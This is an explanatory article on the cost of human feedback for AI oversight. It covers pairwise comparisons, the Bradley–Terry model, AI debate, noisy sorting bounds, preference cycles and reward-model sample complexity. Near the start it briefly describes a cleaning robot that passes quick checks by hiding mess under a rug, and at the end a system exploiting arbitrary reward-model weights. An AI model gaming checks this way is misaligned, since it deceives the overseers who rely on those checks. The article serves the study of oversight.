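# How the cost of human feedback grows in pairwise comparison and debate

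## Counting what human feedback costs

Human feedback is information people give about an AI system's outputs, such as which of two answers is better, whether a step in an argument is right, or whether a summary leaves something out. Developers use it to train systems towards behaviour people want and to check systems after training. Every piece of feedback takes somebody's time. An AI system can write a thousand answers while a person reads one, so the supply of human judgements limits how closely anyone can supervise the system. Research on this limit is called *scalable oversight*.

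In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues gave an early definition of the problem as using limited human oversight effectively when training AI (cited in Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). They illustrated it with an office-cleaning robot. The owner wants a robot whose work would satisfy someone who spent a few hours inspecting the office. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so trainers rely on quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can pass them by hiding the mess under a rug.

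Recent prices suggest how tight the limit is. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one preference example from a crowdworker costs $1.30 to $1.55, against one or two cents for an example that language models write and label themselves. Expert judgement costs far more. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI models on realistic professional tasks, and *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that an expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work on a task new to that expert, which comes to $86 at median wages. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for physicists, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which places such specialists with AI labs, said it was paying out about $2 million a day when Fortune (2026) wrote about it in January; by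 August, the figure in The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) was more than $4 million. Even so, Mercor's chief executive puts the labs' demand at three to four times what the company can supply, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*.

Human feedback costs about a hundred times as much as machine feedback, yet Banerjee and colleagues found that machine-made examples trained models at least as well as human ones at every budget where they tried both. But a language model scored those comparisons, and before trusting it the researchers labelled 50 comparisons per task themselves to measure how often it agreed with them. Even with machine-made labels, people still have to check the model that does the scoring.

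### Comparisons, scores and debates

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two outputs for the same request and says which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is often much easier than writing an ideal answer.

The Bradley–Terry model links these choices to scores. It assumes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B is

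P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B has a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.73, which means about 73 people in 100 would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because the formula uses only the difference. Comparisons alone therefore can't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

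A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a single number as a score. Developers fit it to recorded comparisons so that its scores predict people's choices. It can then score outputs that no person has judged, and the developers train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two AI debaters state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. Each debater is trained to win, and the proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

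### Orders of growth

A cost that is manageable for ten outputs can be too high for a thousand. The order of growth describes how a cost rises with the size of the task, n, ignoring constant factors. For large n, a cost is O(n²) if it grows at most in proportion to n², Ω(n²) if it grows at least that fast, and Θ(n²) if both hold. The table uses base-2 logarithms, so log n is the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1.

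| n | n log n | n² |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 33 | 100 |
| 100 | 664 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 9,966 | 1,000,000 |

Comparing every output with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is Θ(n²). For a thousand outputs, that is 499,500 comparisons, or 16,650 hours at two minutes each. A good sorting procedure needs on the order of n log n comparisons, which for a thousand outputs is roughly 10,000, or about 330 hours.

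This notation leaves out constant factors, but they still affect how many judgements people have to make. A method that takes 50 judgements per output has a lower order of growth than comparing every pair, yet it needs more judgements on any list shorter than 101 outputs. Many real projects with human judges are about that size.

### Three factors

The time that people spend on a project is a product:

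**total human time = number of questions judged × judgements per question × minutes per judgement**

In GDPval, Patwardhan's team drew three outputs from each AI model on each of 220 tasks, and three experts compared each output with a human professional's work. That makes 660 questions per model with three judgements each, or 1,980 judgements. Each judgement took over an hour on average, so the total is more than 1,980 hours per model, about one person's working year. The 109-minute figure would bring the total to nearly 3,600 hours, though later judgements of the same task may well take less time than the first.

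When the judgements on one question differ in length, the last factor, time per judgement, is an average. *MAADBench* (2026) describes a procedure for labelling an agent trace, the record of everything an AI agent did on a task. One annotator spends 35 minutes on the trace, and four others then spend 20 minutes each checking the result. One question thus takes five judgements averaging 23 minutes, or 115 minutes in all.

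Paying for more than one judgement per question helps because people disagree. Experts on GDPval agreed with each other 71% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry example above, a single judge picks the better answer with probability 0.73, the majority of three independent judges with probability 0.82, and the majority of five with probability 0.88. Close calls need many more judges. If the two scores differ by only 0.2, a single judge is right 55% of the time, and it takes a panel of about 85 to reach 0.82.

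A method can cut one factor and raise another. Suppose an AI system writes 200 long reports and one reader needs an hour to judge each. The total human time is 200 × 1 × 60 minutes, or 200 hours. Splitting each report into 30 claims that a person can check in three minutes makes each judgement twenty times shorter, but it raises the number of questions to 6,000 and the total to 300 hours. If two AI debaters instead pick out a single disputed claim in each report, the number of questions falls back to 200. A claim on which two capable debaters disagree is probably hard, so suppose each claim takes three people ten minutes each. The total is then 100 hours. With nine people per claim, it would be 300 hours.

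The product leaves out the cost of finding suitable judges, which comes before any judging. In the experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged AI debates about COVID-19, selecting the participants cost $1,973. A total in hours also does not show how long the judgements will take to arrive. A hundred people can complete 100 hours of judging in an afternoon, but one person would take much longer, and that delay matters when an AI agent has to wait for approval before it acts.

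### Four units that look alike

Papers that measure the human feedback needed for oversight use similar names for different quantities, and the same method can have a low count in one unit and a high count in another.

Work on ranking and reward models usually counts *comparisons*. Each comparison is one human judgement, so the count combines the first two factors of the product but leaves out the third. Choosing between two one-line jokes counts the same as choosing between two 40-page contracts.

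Much of the theory of debate measures human feedback by counting *questions to the human oracle*, a black-box model of human judgement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents the oracle as a function that takes any question, written as a binary string, and returns yes or no. The question need not be a comparison; it could be whether a contract clause is enforceable. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets both the debaters and the judge consult the oracle, but only the judge's questions take up human time. The debaters predict the answers from what they have learned about people, whereas each question the judge asks during training goes to a human rater. After training, the procedure needs no human feedback. In the paper's theorems, the number of questions the judge asks stays constant however long the disputed computation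 is. However, the formal model counts each answer as one step regardless of the question's length, while real raters take longer over longer questions.

*Bits of transcript read* are a finer unit. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. This number can be as low as 23 bits, the paper's bound for a computation of about a million elementary steps. The measure does not include the length of the transcript, and in that example one debater writes about a million bits, almost none of which the judge reads. The effort per bit also varies, because anyone can read a 0 or a 1 quickly but may need an hour to understand the claim it stands for. The paper uses the measure for how much human oversight a debate needs, which is fair for the idealised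 judge in its proofs. For a human judge, the conversion from bits to hours is an assumption that would need testing.

A budget has to cover the *minutes* people spend giving feedback, which experimenters can measure directly. In the COVID-19 experiment, 51 people judged 448 debates at about 11 minutes each, or about 82 hours in total. Each GDPval comparison took several times as long. These averages each hold for one group of people on one kind of task, and they don't give an order of growth. The theorems give orders of growth but no times in minutes. Forecasting the cost of supervising next year's systems requires both, and few papers provide both.

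### What the savings are for

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives two reasons for wanting scalable oversight: frequent human evaluation costs too much, and some behaviour is too complex for people to evaluate well. Papers often give both reasons together, but the two reasons lead to different criteria for success.

On one view, people could judge nearly any single output if they spent long enough on it, and the aim is better supervision per hour of human time. The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives the example of a contract. An expert can read the whole contract and should, because misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but a full expert reading for every training label is impractical. If a company can spend 10,000 hours reviewing a million actions by its AI agents, reviewers have 36 seconds per action and will miss anything that takes longer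 to notice. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output is in danger of overwhelming human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of those companies' new code.

On the ability view, the hard cases are tasks that people could not judge however much they were paid. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Irving and colleagues raised the same worry in 2018, using Go as an example. A novice cannot tell whether a superhuman program's move is good, and paying the novice for another hour would not help. If a second copy of the program plays the best replies until the game ends, the novice only has to count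 the score.

If judging one action would use up a project's entire budget, it hardly matters whether the task is impossible or merely too expensive, but most actions cost far less than that to judge. For these, a practical way to tell the two problems apart is to give judges twice as much time. If they make noticeably fewer mistakes, the problem is at least partly cost, but if they make just as many, a larger budget will not fix it.

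Results about sorting, reward models and the choice of pairs are almost entirely about the cost of human feedback. Developers can use them to work out how few judgements they need, assuming each judgement is more likely to favour the better output than the worse one. When that assumption fails, more judgements don't solve the problem. If people see no difference between two answers, the majority of a thousand votes is still a coin toss. If a persuasive wrong answer wins 60% of the time, the majority of a thousand votes will almost certainly be wrong.

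Debate theorems bear on both views, to different degrees. Irving's group showed that if the debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle questions far beyond those whose answers it could check alone. This is the ability view in mathematical form. The 2023 theorems are closer to the cost view. They require debaters who can set out their reasoning so that a careful and possibly very long human analysis could judge it, and they show that debate reduces how much of that analysis anyone has to do.

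Experiments can measure the cost of human feedback by timing judges. To measure ability, they have to test people on things they could not have judged alone, yet the experimenter needs to know the right answers. Bowman and colleagues got around this problem by using tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided participants and the AI model both fail. Participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done without it. Such an experiment can't be scored on tasks where specialists also fail, because nobody knows the right answers.

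## How many comparisons it takes to rank a list of outputs

Suppose a developer has n outputs written for the same request and wants people to rank them from best to worst. The developer knows nothing about the outputs except the results of comparing them with each other. (If the outputs had measurable features, comparing two of them would also give information about the rest. In that case, Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* that a number of comparisons almost proportional to n is enough.) To begin with, suppose also that the outputs have a true order and that people never make mistakes.

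### Answers without errors

Comparing every pair of n outputs takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 499,500 for a thousand outputs, because each output is compared with n − 1 others and each comparison involves two outputs. Most of these comparisons are unnecessary, because if A beats B and B beats C, we can rank A above C without comparing them directly.

Sorting procedures avoid unnecessary comparisons. In binary insertion, the judge keeps a ranked list and adds one output at a time. The judge compares the new output with the one in the middle of the list, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on until only one place is left. Each comparison halves the number of possible places, so the thousandth output needs at most 10 comparisons, and ranking all 1,000 takes at most 8,977. The usual rule of thumb, n log₂ n, gives 9,966.

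No method can do much better than binary insertion. A list of n outputs has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. Each comparison has two possible answers, so m comparisons can distinguish at most 2^m orders, and a method that always finds the right order needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Sorting Capacity*, give this as roughly n log₂ n − 1.44n. For a thousand outputs, the bound is 8,530 comparisons, only 5% below the worst case for binary insertion.

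The saving depends on using each answer to choose the next pair. Two outputs that are adjacent in the true order have to be compared directly, because comparisons with other outputs can't show which of the two ranks higher. Someone who drew pairs at random would have to compare nearly all 499,500 before every adjacent pair had come up.

If only the best output matters, a knockout tournament is enough. Each comparison eliminates the loser, so one output is left after n − 1 comparisons. This is also the minimum, because every output except the best has to lose at least once and each comparison produces one loser. A thousand outputs take 999 comparisons, or 33 hours at two minutes each, about a tenth of the time for a full ranking. The runner-up must have lost directly to the winner, which met only about ten opponents, so a second knockout among those ten finds it in nine more comparisons.

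### Ranking several outputs in one sitting

A person can also rank several outputs at once. OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine outputs per prompt to collect comparisons faster for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The team then trained a reward model on every pair of outputs in each ranking. Four outputs give six pairs and nine give 36, so the 33,000 training prompts would yield about 200,000 pairs if every prompt had four outputs and 1.2 million if every prompt had nine.

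The 36 pairs are not independent pieces of evidence. Nine outputs have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5, bits of information. A single two-way choice carries at most one bit. Someone collecting the same ranking pair by pair would need at most 19 comparisons, and the answers for the other 17 pairs would follow from those.

This overlap caused overfitting when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. After a single pass, the reward model fitted the examples it had seen at the expense of predicting new ones, because each output could appear in up to eight pairs and influence the model each time. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging them. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that without this averaging, prompts with more outputs would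 dominate the training: a prompt with nine outputs would count six times as much as one with four.

A ranking does save reading time. Nineteen separate comparisons give the reader 38 texts to read, while a ranking gives them nine, though they may reread some. A developer who reports "36 comparisons per prompt" has collected about half that much information, but may well have paid for less labour than 19 separate comparisons would take.

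Whether larger groups also reduce the number of judgements depends on how reliable people are. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, studied a simpler task in which a person sees m outputs and picks the best. If the answers are almost always right, ranking all n outputs takes on the order of n log n / log m choices, so showing nine at a time instead of two cuts the number by a factor of about three. But if people choose according to the many-output version of the Bradley–Terry model, larger groups do not lower the order of growth in the worst case, because most of the judgements go into distinguishing outputs of similar quality, and showing other outputs alongside them helps little.

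### Answers that are sometimes wrong

InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If two people each err independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)² + p². Under that assumption, 72.6% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 16%. In binary insertion, a single wrong answer can send an output to the wrong half of the list, and no later comparison corrects the mistake.

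Asking each question several times and taking the majority answer reduces errors, but Wang and colleagues show that any fixed number of repeats fails once the list is long enough. If 20% of answers are wrong, the majority of five is still wrong 6% of the time, which makes about 520 errors over 8,977 comparisons. To bring the expected number of errors below one, each comparison needs 31 votes, or roughly 278,000 judgements in total. A longer list would need more votes per comparison.

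A better method spends its repeats where they matter. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out exactly what the best possible method costs when each answer is wrong with a fixed probability p, independently of all other answers, including earlier answers about the same pair. The number of comparisons is

[1 / I(p) + 1 / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))] × n log₂ n,

where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). They proved that a method achieves this and that no method beats it, apart from terms that become negligible as n grows.

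The term 1/I(p) is the number of answers needed to get one bit of information. An answer that is wrong 20% of the time provides 0.278 bits instead of one, so collecting enough information to identify the order takes 1/0.278 ≈ 3.60 times as many answers.

The remaining comparisons are needed to confirm the ranking. Even someone given the correct ranking would have to check that each output beats the next one. With 999 such pairs, each check can be wrong no more than about once in a thousand times. At 20% error, each vote for A multiplies by four the odds that A is better, so a lead of five votes gives odds of 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1. The lead grows by an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 votes per answer, so a lead of five takes about 8.3 answers. Over the whole list, that adds 0.83 × n log₂ n comparisons. The full factor is 3.60 + 0.83 = 4.43, or about 44,000 comparisons for a thousand outputs.

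Gu and Xu proved that the overlap between the two costs is negligible, even though an answer that helps to check two neighbours could also help to place them. Getting every output into roughly the right neighbourhood already takes nearly all the information, and the careful comparisons within each neighbourhood are needed in addition. Their method first places the outputs roughly, by sorting a small sample and using it to divide the rest into short groups, and then sorts each group with great care.

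The table applies their formula to a thousand outputs.

| Share of wrong answers | Factor | Comparisons |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 2.28 | 22,700 |
| 20% | 4.43 | 44,100 |
| 30% | 10.5 | 104,000 |
| 40% | 43.0 | 428,000 |

These numbers are rough estimates, because a list of a thousand is short enough for the neglected terms to matter. They still show how quickly sorting loses its advantage as judges become less reliable. At 40% error, a sort needs almost as many judgements as there are pairs.

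Finding only the best output takes far fewer judgements than ranking the whole list, because a knockout tournament can use fewer judgements per match in the early rounds. Most matches take place in those rounds, and a mistake there matters only if it eliminates the best output, which plays just one match per round. Suppose each judgement has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a match ends when one output leads by three votes in the first round, four in the second, and so on up to twelve in the final. The best of a thousand outputs then wins about 98% of the time, after some 6,600 judgements. For a fixed risk of failure, the total grows only in proportion to the number of outputs. *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions* (2023) gives tight bounds on how the total depends on the error rate and the accepted risk.

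### Errors that repeat

So far we have assumed that each time a comparison is repeated, there is a new, independent chance of a right answer. That is reasonable when mistakes come from slips of attention, but a fluent output with a hidden mistake may fool the same person again, and other people too.

In *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling*, Braverman and Mossel (2007) studied the extreme case, in which asking about the same pair again always gives the same answer. As before, each answer has some chance of being wrong. Their example is a soccer league that has to rank its teams from matches it cannot replay.

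In this case no amount of judging recovers the true order. Suppose every answer has the same 20% chance of being wrong, and take two outputs that are neighbours in the true order. Every other output is either better than both or worse than both, so only their one direct comparison gives evidence of which is better. On a list of a thousand outputs, any method will therefore put at least about 200 of the 999 neighbouring pairs in the wrong order on average.

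The approximate order can still be recovered. Braverman and Mossel studied the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. They proved that, with high probability, outputs in this ranking are on average only a constant number of places from their true positions, and none is more than O(log n) places away. O(n log n) comparisons are enough to find such a ranking. The number of comparisons therefore has the same order of growth as with independent errors, but the resulting ranking is approximate instead of exact.

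The 2007 proof bounds the running time by a power of n, but at a 20% error rate the exponent is about 850,000. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that takes only O(n log n) time and keeps outputs just as close to their true places, provided that fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this closeness by more than a constant factor. It is not known whether sorting can be this fast at every error rate up to one half.

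Human errors are presumably a mix of fixed and independent ones. Giving repeated comparisons to different people makes some fixed errors independent, but it doesn't correct mistakes that most people share.

### Near-ties

A single error rate for all pairs is also unrealistic, since under the Bradley–Terry model people split more evenly the closer two outputs' scores are. The margin, Δ, is the distance from an even split, so it is 0.1 for a 60:40 split and 0.01 for a 51:49 split.

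The number of judgements needed to settle a pair grows as 1/Δ². After Q judgements, the better output has on average QΔ votes more than half, and chance typically moves its count up or down by about √Q/2 votes. Because QΔ grows faster than √Q/2, the advantage eventually exceeds the chance variation, but it is only clear once Q is well above 1/(4Δ²). Reducing the margin Δ to a tenth therefore means a hundred times as many judgements. Being right 95% of the time takes about 68 judgements if judges favour the better output 60:40, and about 6,800 if they favour it 51:49. At two minutes per judgement, that is a little over two hours in the first case and about 225 hours in the second. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) explains the same dependence with Hoeffding's inequality, a more cautious bound that would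 require about 150 and 15,000 judgements.

For a whole list, Ren and colleagues proved that an exact ranking takes on the order of

Σᵢ (1/Δᵢ²) × [log log(1/Δᵢ) + log(n/δ)]

comparisons. The sum runs over all outputs, Δᵢ is the margin between output i and its closest rival, and δ is the accepted chance of getting the ranking wrong. No method that has to work on every list can do better by more than a constant factor, under some mild conditions and provided that outputs further apart in the order are never harder to tell apart.

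Earlier bounds used the smallest margin on the list for every output, which can make them much larger than a bound that uses each output's own margin. Suppose that 998 of a thousand outputs have a margin of 0.1 and the other two are nearly tied, with a margin of 0.01. The sum of 1/Δᵢ² is 998 × 100 + 2 × 10,000 = 119,800. Using the smallest margin for all thousand outputs gives 10 million.

Nobody knows the margins in advance, but the method that Ren and colleagues propose does not require them. It first assumes that a new output has a large margin, and so is easy to place, and tries to insert it. If the true margin is smaller, the attempt will very probably either place the output correctly or return "unsure". After an "unsure", the method tries again with a smaller assumed margin and more comparisons.

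These bounds also imply that sorting takes close to n log n comparisons only if neighbours in the ranking stay easy to tell apart however long the list becomes. That seems unlikely for a thousand answers sampled from the same AI model. If the quality of the outputs varies within a fixed range, a longer list pushes neighbours closer together. For example, if a thousand Bradley–Terry scores are spread evenly over a range of 4, neighbours differ by 0.004, which gives a margin of 0.001. The sum of 1/Δᵢ² is then a billion, and for a fixed range it grows as n³.

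In practice, the exact order is rarely worth that many comparisons. An approximate ranking may swap two outputs whenever the margin between them is below some tolerance ε. Ren and colleagues cite methods that find such a ranking with on the order of (n/ε²) log(n/δ) comparisons, under assumptions that the Bradley–Terry model satisfies. With a tolerance of 0.1, the leading factor falls from a billion to 100,000.

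Heckel and colleagues proved that a good model of how people choose hardly reduces the number of comparisons further. They rank each output by its *Borda score*, the probability that it beats another output drawn at random from the list. Their algorithm compares outputs with random opponents, counts the wins, and stops testing an output once its place is clear. It requires no assumptions about how the win probabilities are related. The number of comparisons is again a sum of inverse squares, this time of the gaps between scores. Even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, an algorithm that uses it can reduce this number by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no comparison has a nearly certain result.

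Relying on the model is also risky when the data don't fit it. In a simulation with ten outputs, Heckel and colleagues started from Bradley–Terry win probabilities and replaced a growing share of them with random numbers. As that share grew, two algorithms designed for well-ordered data needed many more comparisons and often failed to find the best output, while the algorithm without assumptions continued to work.

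Other assumptions greatly reduce the number of comparisons. If the better output almost always wins, sorting needs on the order of n log n comparisons and the Borda algorithm n² log n. Ren and colleagues give an example in which every better output beats every worse one with the same probability, say 60%. Borda scores then lie only about 1/n apart, so the Borda algorithm needs at least on the order of n³ log n comparisons, whereas insertion still needs n log n. The saving in this example comes from a guaranteed minimum margin, and the particular curve that links scores to choices matters much less.

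### When preferences run in a circle

All these methods assume a true order, but a group's preferences may not form one. Suppose three people rank three outputs from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A single person can also produce a cycle by judging accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next.

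Sorting procedures do not detect cycles. Even when cycles exist, on the order of n log n comparisons produce a list in which every output beats the one directly below it (Arora and Kumar, 2026, *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*), but an output may lose to others further down. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The winner of a knockout among them depends on which pair meets first. If A meets B first, C wins, and if B meets C first, A wins.

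The developer therefore has to decide what "best" means. A *Condorcet winner* beats every other output by a majority, and a list with cycles may not have one. A *Copeland winner* beats the largest number of other outputs, by any margin. A *Borda winner* has the highest Borda score. These can be different outputs. Suppose A beats both B and C by 51:49, and B beats C by 90:10. A is the Condorcet and Copeland winner, but B is the Borda winner, with a score of (49 + 90)/2 = 69.5% to A's 51%.

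If each comparison reveals the majority's view without error, finding a Condorcet winner among n outputs, or establishing that there is none, takes at most 2n − ⌊log₂ n⌋ − 2 comparisons, a known result that *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Dey, 2016) builds on. For a thousand outputs, that is 1,989 comparisons. A knockout tournament uses 999 of them and leaves one candidate, which must then be compared with every output it has not yet met. It has already won at least nine matches, so at most 990 comparisons remain.

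Finding Copeland winners takes far more comparisons. Dey proved that finding all of them requires comparing every pair in the worst case. Suppose 1,001 outputs form a ring in which each beats the next 500 and loses to the 500 behind it. Each has 500 wins, so all are Copeland winners. If a single result were reversed, the output that lost a win would no longer be a winner. A method that skipped any of the 500,500 pairs could not detect a reversal in that pair, so it could not be sure of finding the right set of winners.

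Finding just one Copeland winner still takes on the order of n² comparisons, according to Arora and Kumar. They give the same order for the *top cycle*, the smallest group whose members all beat every output outside it. If the developer will settle for a "king", an output that beats every other either directly or through one intermediary, O(n^1.5) comparisons are enough. For a thousand outputs, n^1.5 is about 32,000. Fewer comparisons are also needed when the cycles involve only a few outputs. Dey shows that if the top cycle has at most k members, nk comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to identify both the top cycle and the Copeland winners.

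With noisy answers, finding the Borda winner can take fewer comparisons than finding the Condorcet winner. If the Borda winner's score leads all others by a fixed amount, the number of judgements each output needs against random opponents barely depends on the length of the list. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) gives a total that is linear in n in such favourable cases, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas the best general bounds then known for the Condorcet winner grew at least as fast as n². If every majority were at least 60:40, one could find the Condorcet winner by repeating each of the 1,989 comparisons often enough to trust it, and the total would stay near n log n.

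Developers who train on human preferences have usually chosen the Borda winner without saying so. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that standard training with a Bradley–Terry reward model emulates Borda's rule and can pass over a Condorcet winner. The weakness of Borda's rule is that irrelevant alternatives affect the result. In the example above, B wins only because it does so well against C, and A would win if C were removed from the list.

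How much this matters depends on how often people's judgements of AI outputs form cycles, and there is little evidence on that. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of preference labels, calls human preferences "often intransitive" and associates cycles with subjective tasks and near-ties, but this claim is an impression from curating labels, not a measured rate. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) attributes cycles to differences among the people who give feedback. It also notes that models that predict the winner of each pair directly can represent cycles, but need on the order of K² predictions to rank K outputs.

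Most studies that do count cycles have not counted them in human judgments. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) measured cycles on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI answers, but used language models as judges. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) took answers from the same dataset and deliberately built cycles by changing the criterion between pairs, for example comparing one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. The resulting datasets, of 216 to 363 examples, show how changing criteria can create a cycle but not how often people change criteria.

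A theoretical estimate comes from *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), which considers random preferences. Under these, any three outputs form a cycle with probability at least 1/18. Dividing a list into separate groups of three shows that the chance of a cycle is at least about 16% for nine outputs and 44% for thirty, and that a cycle is almost certain for a thousand. These figures probably overstate the problem, because real preferences are not random and most people prefer a correct answer to gibberish. A cycle among mediocre outputs also wouldn't matter to someone who only wants the best one.

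Even a direct count of human cycles would need careful interpretation, because ordinary mistakes produce them too. If three outputs have a true order and each of the three comparisons has a 20% chance of being wrong, the recorded answers will form a cycle 16% of the time. Rankings, by contrast, hide cycles, because someone who puts nine outputs in order, as InstructGPT's labellers did, cannot record one. To establish that a cycle is real, an experimenter has to settle each of its three pairs separately, which takes about 200 judgements in total if all three split 60:40. If cycles are most common among near-ties, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests, the typical case will take far more. At 51:49, a single set of three outputs takes about 20,000 judgements.

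## Learning a reward model so that comparisons carry over to new outputs

The ranking methods above cannot rank an output until someone compares it with another, so every new output requires more comparisons. Reward models avoid this by scoring outputs on features they share. If people keep preferring answers that cite evidence, a reward model can score a new answer partly on whether it cites evidence, without a new comparison. The number of comparisons needed then depends mainly on how many features matter to people, and much less on how many outputs there are.

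### How features limit the possible rankings

In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) calculated how many comparisons such structure can save. They assume that each output has a known position in a k-dimensional space, with one dimension for each feature, and that a person prefers whichever output is closer to an unknown ideal point. Rankings by a weighted sum of the features are a special case.

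With one feature, the method is a binary search. Suppose a thousand summaries differ only in length, and a reader prefers those closer to some ideal length. If the reader prefers a 100-word summary to a 200-word one, the ideal length is below 150 words, the midpoint between them. A thousand summaries have up to 499,500 such midpoints, which divide the possible lengths into up to 499,501 intervals. Every ideal length within an interval gives the same ranking. Each comparison can halve the remaining intervals, so 19 comparisons are enough to find the ranking. Without the length information, ranking a thousand outputs takes at least 8,530 comparisons.

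With k features, each comparison divides the space along a plane halfway between the two outputs. The planes for all pairs of n outputs create about n^(2k) / (2^k k!) regions, again with one ranking per region. Each answer provides at most one bit, so the number of comparisons needed to find the ranking is at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of regions, which is about 2k log₂ n for long lists. For a thousand outputs, the full logarithm gives a minimum of 37 comparisons with two features and about 168 with ten.

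With two or more features, some arrangements of outputs need many more comparisons than this. A region can have n − 1 sides, and crossing each side changes the result of one comparison. To rule out all the neighbouring rankings, the judge has to make all n − 1 comparisons, or 999 for a thousand outputs. The number of comparisons therefore still grows in proportion to n in the worst case.

Jamieson and Nowak consider such arrangements untypical. They proved that if all possible rankings are equally likely, a simple procedure needs only on the order of k log n comparisons on average. It adds outputs one at a time in random order and skips any comparison whose result already follows from earlier answers. Those answers soon confine the ideal point to a tiny region, and a new comparison is needed only if it would divide that region. For the j-th output, each of the j − 1 possible comparisons has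 a chance on the order of 1/j² of doing so. The expected number of new questions is therefore proportional to 1/j, and the total over the whole list is proportional to log n. Skipping redundant questions is essential, because with two features and randomly drawn pairs, even a 50% chance of determining the ranking takes at least 353,000 of the 499,500 possible comparisons.

Features also stop reducing the number of comparisons needed when there are as many features as outputs. If n is at most k + 1, all n! orders are possible. Liu and colleagues report that LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, computes 4,096 features for a piece of text. If a reward can depend on all of them, a thousand answers to one request could be ranked in any order. The features become useful when the same weights apply to many thousands of requests.

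### How quickly the scores become accurate

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied that case. In their model, an output's score is a weighted sum of k known features, and people choose between outputs according to the Bradley–Terry model. The developer collects M comparisons and finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then at most

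C × √((k + log(1/δ)) / M),

where C does not depend on k or M. The error is the typical mistake (the root mean square) in the predicted score differences, taken over the pairs that people compared.

The formula doesn't include the number of outputs. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many to keep the error the same. For √(k/M) to fall to 0.1, a developer needs 1,000 comparisons with ten features and 409,600 with 4,096. These figures show only how the requirement grows, because the theorem doesn't give C a numerical value. The 409,600 figure may be too high, since Zhu and colleagues note that meaningful text usually occupies only a small part of the feature space. The theorem also assumes the features are fixed, but developers usually train the whole network.

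C grows quickly with the range of possible scores. If the largest possible score rises from 1 to 5, the guarantee requires nearly 900 times as many comparisons for the same error. When scores are far apart, people almost always choose the better output, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference.

The guarantee covers only pairs like those in the data. Suppose the two answers in every recorded comparison had the same length. The data would then contain no information about how people value length, so the fitted weight on length would be arbitrary. The reward model could still predict the recorded comparisons very accurately. But a system trained to maximise the model's score can produce answers of any length, and the arbitrary weight may push it towards extremely long or extremely short ones.

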